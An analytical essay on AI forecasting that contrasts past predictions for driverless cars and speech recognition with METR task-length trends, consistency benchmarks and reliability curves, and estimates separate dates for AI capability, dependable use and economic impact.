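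In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap" between models and products. Their argument does not depend on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that readers who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

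### How well the premises fit the old cases

The forecasts companies gave the public were too early, but this is less true of experts' forecasts. The dates speech researchers gave for new methods were much too late, and Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general erred about equally in both directions. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano recalls that the three people he talked to who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy to give even a 50 percent chance to driverless taxis in ten cities by 2023.

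The explanation in the second premise fits driverless cars best. Rare failures kept them in testing for years after they could give a visitor a perfect ride. The last few percent of reliability was not the main obstacle for dictation or household robots, since many people who could have dictated accurately preferred to type, and the robots still lacked basic abilities. Speech recognition also shows that computing can advance in large steps. After years of slow progress, neural networks removed about a third of the errors on one telephone test.

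The better explanation, from Second Thoughts, is that some difficulties appear only after engineers have solved earlier ones. The essay, from about 2023, applied this to human-level AI and predicted that it would take decades. It argued that the impressive results of the time all came from tasks that needed no background knowledge and in which a qualified person could finish each part in a few minutes without backtracking.

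Three years later, half of that diagnosis is out of date, because AI models now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours and cannot be done in a single pass. The other half, about background knowledge, is still accurate.

### AI forecasts that were too late

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a prize contest to forecast AI's scores on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems. The best system then solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent only in 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent in June 2022, less than a year after the forecast and three years earlier than expected.

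Extending a trend could also give dates that were too late. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers put this at about 50 minutes for the best models and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend by twenty months gives

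50 minutes × 2^(20/7) ≈ 360 minutes

or six hours in November 2026. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On the old trend, 27 hours would have come in early 2028.

These measurements are rough. In January METR (2026) estimated the task length of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 27-hour estimate has the same relative error, the true figure could be as low as ten hours, which is still more than six.

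QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The organisers revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The scores also do not show that anyone's forecast was wrong. But such a large rise in fourteen months is hard to reconcile with the premise that the last part of a task takes longest.

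Later results may also arrive faster because AI now helps to develop AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied this effect from inside the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its successors). Mowshowitz places this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose predictions for 2025 had been too early.

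Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate still changed some forecasters' minds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that he now expected it to automate that research sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could hold it back.

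None of the three older technologies had a comparable effect on its own development. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, cannot help design the next robot. Karpathy thinks this difference is smaller than it looks, since engineers have long used search engines and programming tools to build better software, and economic growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year throughout. But if METR's estimate is right, a doubling of the pace is much larger than the small effect of those earlier tools.

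### Copies, retries and tests

To serve more passengers, Waymo has to build, insure, clean and park more cars. An AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release if it has enough computers. Patel made this point to Karpathy, who agreed that software is "a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

Patel also argued that much of the delay in self-driving came from teaching cars to see and to apply some common sense, abilities that general AI models now have whatever the job. If so, moving an AI model into a new profession would be more like taking a working driverless car to another city than like starting again. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still make many mistakes. He also expected AI to face unsettled questions of law and insurance, and people to find ways to obstruct it, as they did by putting traffic cones on the hoods of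 driverless cars.

The harm a mistake can do also differs between driving and other tasks. Christiano points out that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Programmers can test their code before anyone uses it, so he thinks driverless cars don't show that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Karpathy's example of leaked personal data is a fair reply for some software, but it doesn't apply to a draft that an editor will read or a program that one person writes to use for one afternoon.

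As with household robots, retries help only if someone or something detects the failure. Another attempt must also be likely to go better, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna was right on 74.8 percent of single tries, and it got 85.4 percent of questions right at least once in four tries. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, the figures were 97.8 and 97.9 percent. Its few mistakes were nearly always on questions it got wrong every time, so asking again would hardly have helped.

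### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues designed their test mainly to measure consistency. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details. To pass a group, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models answered correctly on 96 to 98 percent of single tries but passed only 86 percent of the groups on average.

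This supports Karpathy's point about demonstrations, because someone who tried one of these models a few times would rarely see it fail. But success rates multiply over sixteen tries, as they do over the steps of a household chore, and that multiplication explains much of the gap.

The result does not show that the models are less reliable than people. Human volunteers got 90.8 percent right on the 136 questions from which the groups were built. Nobody asked the same person to answer repeatedly, but if people made mistakes at that rate and at random, they would get sixteen in a row only about 21 percent of the time:

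0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21

Kelly and colleagues had also chosen the questions to be hard for AI. They kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and discarded those that too many people got wrong.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Such errors matter more for robots, which depend on seeing correctly, than for work with text. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3 percent of the groups in mathematics and step-by-step procedures.

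The test also shows that reliability improves unevenly. The share of failed tries fell from 14.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 6.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which were released within about four months of each other. It fell only from 3.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 2.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Karpathy's argument that the last mistakes are the hardest to remove, though two pairs of models are not much evidence.

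### Long tasks on tests, shorter ones at work

METR's tasks are easier to start than most real jobs because they are self-contained and precisely described. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to the work a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce, although the chart covers software tasks.

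OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its target of building an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Karpathy had said less than a year earlier that an AI intern was about a decade away, so his prediction could look like another forecast that put the date much too late.

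In November OpenAI published more detail in a second post under the same main title. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A manager would not keep an intern who failed at half of the tasks that take an afternoon. OpenAI's announcement does not yet refute Karpathy, because he had in mind someone you would want to hire, while OpenAI's definition requires only that the system *can* do such tasks.

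Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these company figures with METR's trend, using the length of task that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. For September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). If OpenAI's figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would take just over two years to grow 133-fold, but Naam finds that it has been growing much more slowly than the trend.

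His comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He lists the objection that some of the tasks people gave the agents were impossible. If nobody could have done 15 percent of them, an agent would need to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which it would manage only on very short tasks. The 26.7 hours was also estimated from other benchmarks, not measured. Even so, the correction would have to be enormous to turn 12 minutes into a working day.

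AI also does worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in mathematics and coding than in choosing what to research next. Forecasts that assume AI will soon do a researcher's whole job therefore need a separate reason to expect its judgement to improve.

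### What Christiano learned from losing

Christiano gave driverless taxis in ten cities a 60 percent chance when he made his bets in 2016. Looking back in 2023, he thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and he had given too little weight to experts who knew of obstacles they could not easily put into words. But he thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

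Going from 60 percent to 35 percent divides the odds by about 2.8. The same correction would cut a 50 percent chance of some AI milestone to 26 percent. Christiano does not apply the correction to AI this mechanically. He calls the general lesson about scepticism "a pretty small update", and says his other AI predictions had missed about equally often in both directions. He puts more stress on the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he says is much bigger than test scores suggest.

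In 2023, after thousands of hours thinking about the question, he gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he most respected thought this was too low, whereas people who worked on driverless cars had thought his forecast of 30 percent by 2023 was too high. Insiders can be wrong, and those who build AI gain from optimism, but someone who cites the sceptical car engineers as a reason to trust experts can't then ignore the AI researchers.

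Christiano also says that he had already moved his AI dates later because of the slow progress of driverless cars. Moving his forecast later again for the same reason would count the evidence twice. The argument for later dates is strongest against forecasters who never considered such delays, or who presented a date for a demonstration as a date for widespread use.

### Separate dates for ability, dependable operation and economic effect

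The old cases give little reason to move the date when AI is expected to first be able to do a task. Such forecasts have been both too early and too late, so a forecaster should widen the range of dates in both directions. Tasks that need a robot body or accurate vision are an exception, because the history of household robots and the mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' test both suggest later dates for them.

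The argument for later dates is much stronger for dependable operation, and METR's data allow a rough estimate of the delay. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 14.5 hours 50 percent of the time, but only tasks of about 63 minutes 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent length would have to grow by a factor of 14, or double about 3.8 times, to match the 50 percent length. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, task lengths at 80 percent also grow exponentially, so a stricter standard delays the date without ending the trend.

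METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task's length doubles. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. If 3.8 halvings multiply the odds by four, then

halvings needed = 3.8 × log₄(odds)

Each halving that a stricter standard requires takes one doubling of ability to make up, or 3.6 months at the recent pace.

| Required success rate | Odds | Halvings | Delay after 50% success |
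|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.8 | 1.1 years |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 6.0 | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 12.6 | 3.8 years |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 18.9 | 5.7 years |

So if AI can do a certain day-long software task half the time in 2026, it would do it 99 percent of the time in about 2030. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent means adding two nines, which would take about three to five years at the pace Karpathy saw at Tesla, close to the 3.9 years in the table. At the six years per nine that Waymo's record suggests, it would take twelve years.

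The lower rows extend METR's curve far beyond the data, and the pace of doubling may change. Naam's figures suggest longer delays in real work. Cheap tests and human review could shorten those delays, since a company can use a system that fails one time in ten if the tests or reviewers catch the failures. A forecaster who has a date for 50 percent success should therefore add little for work that is easy to check and several years for work where an unnoticed mistake does serious harm.

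Dates for a large effect on the whole economy should move furthest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If use had grown steadily since OpenAI released ChatGPT four years earlier, at a rate that would reach every business in the twenty years Brooks allows for software, it would now be 20 percent. Adoption is therefore slightly ahead of that pace. But a business counts as a user long before it reorganises its work around AI, and Brooks expects that reorganisation to take decades.

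The best objection is that AI might do this reorganising itself. Patel compares advanced AI to skilled immigrants, who find jobs and start companies without anyone planning how to fit them into the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a gradual start does not prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Both objections depend on AI that can learn how a particular business works and use good judgement without much help, and judgement was where AI was weakest in the 2026 tests. Until that changes, a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy within a year or two of matching people on tests should add at least a decade, and more for hospitals, courts and other places where the law requires a person to take responsibility.
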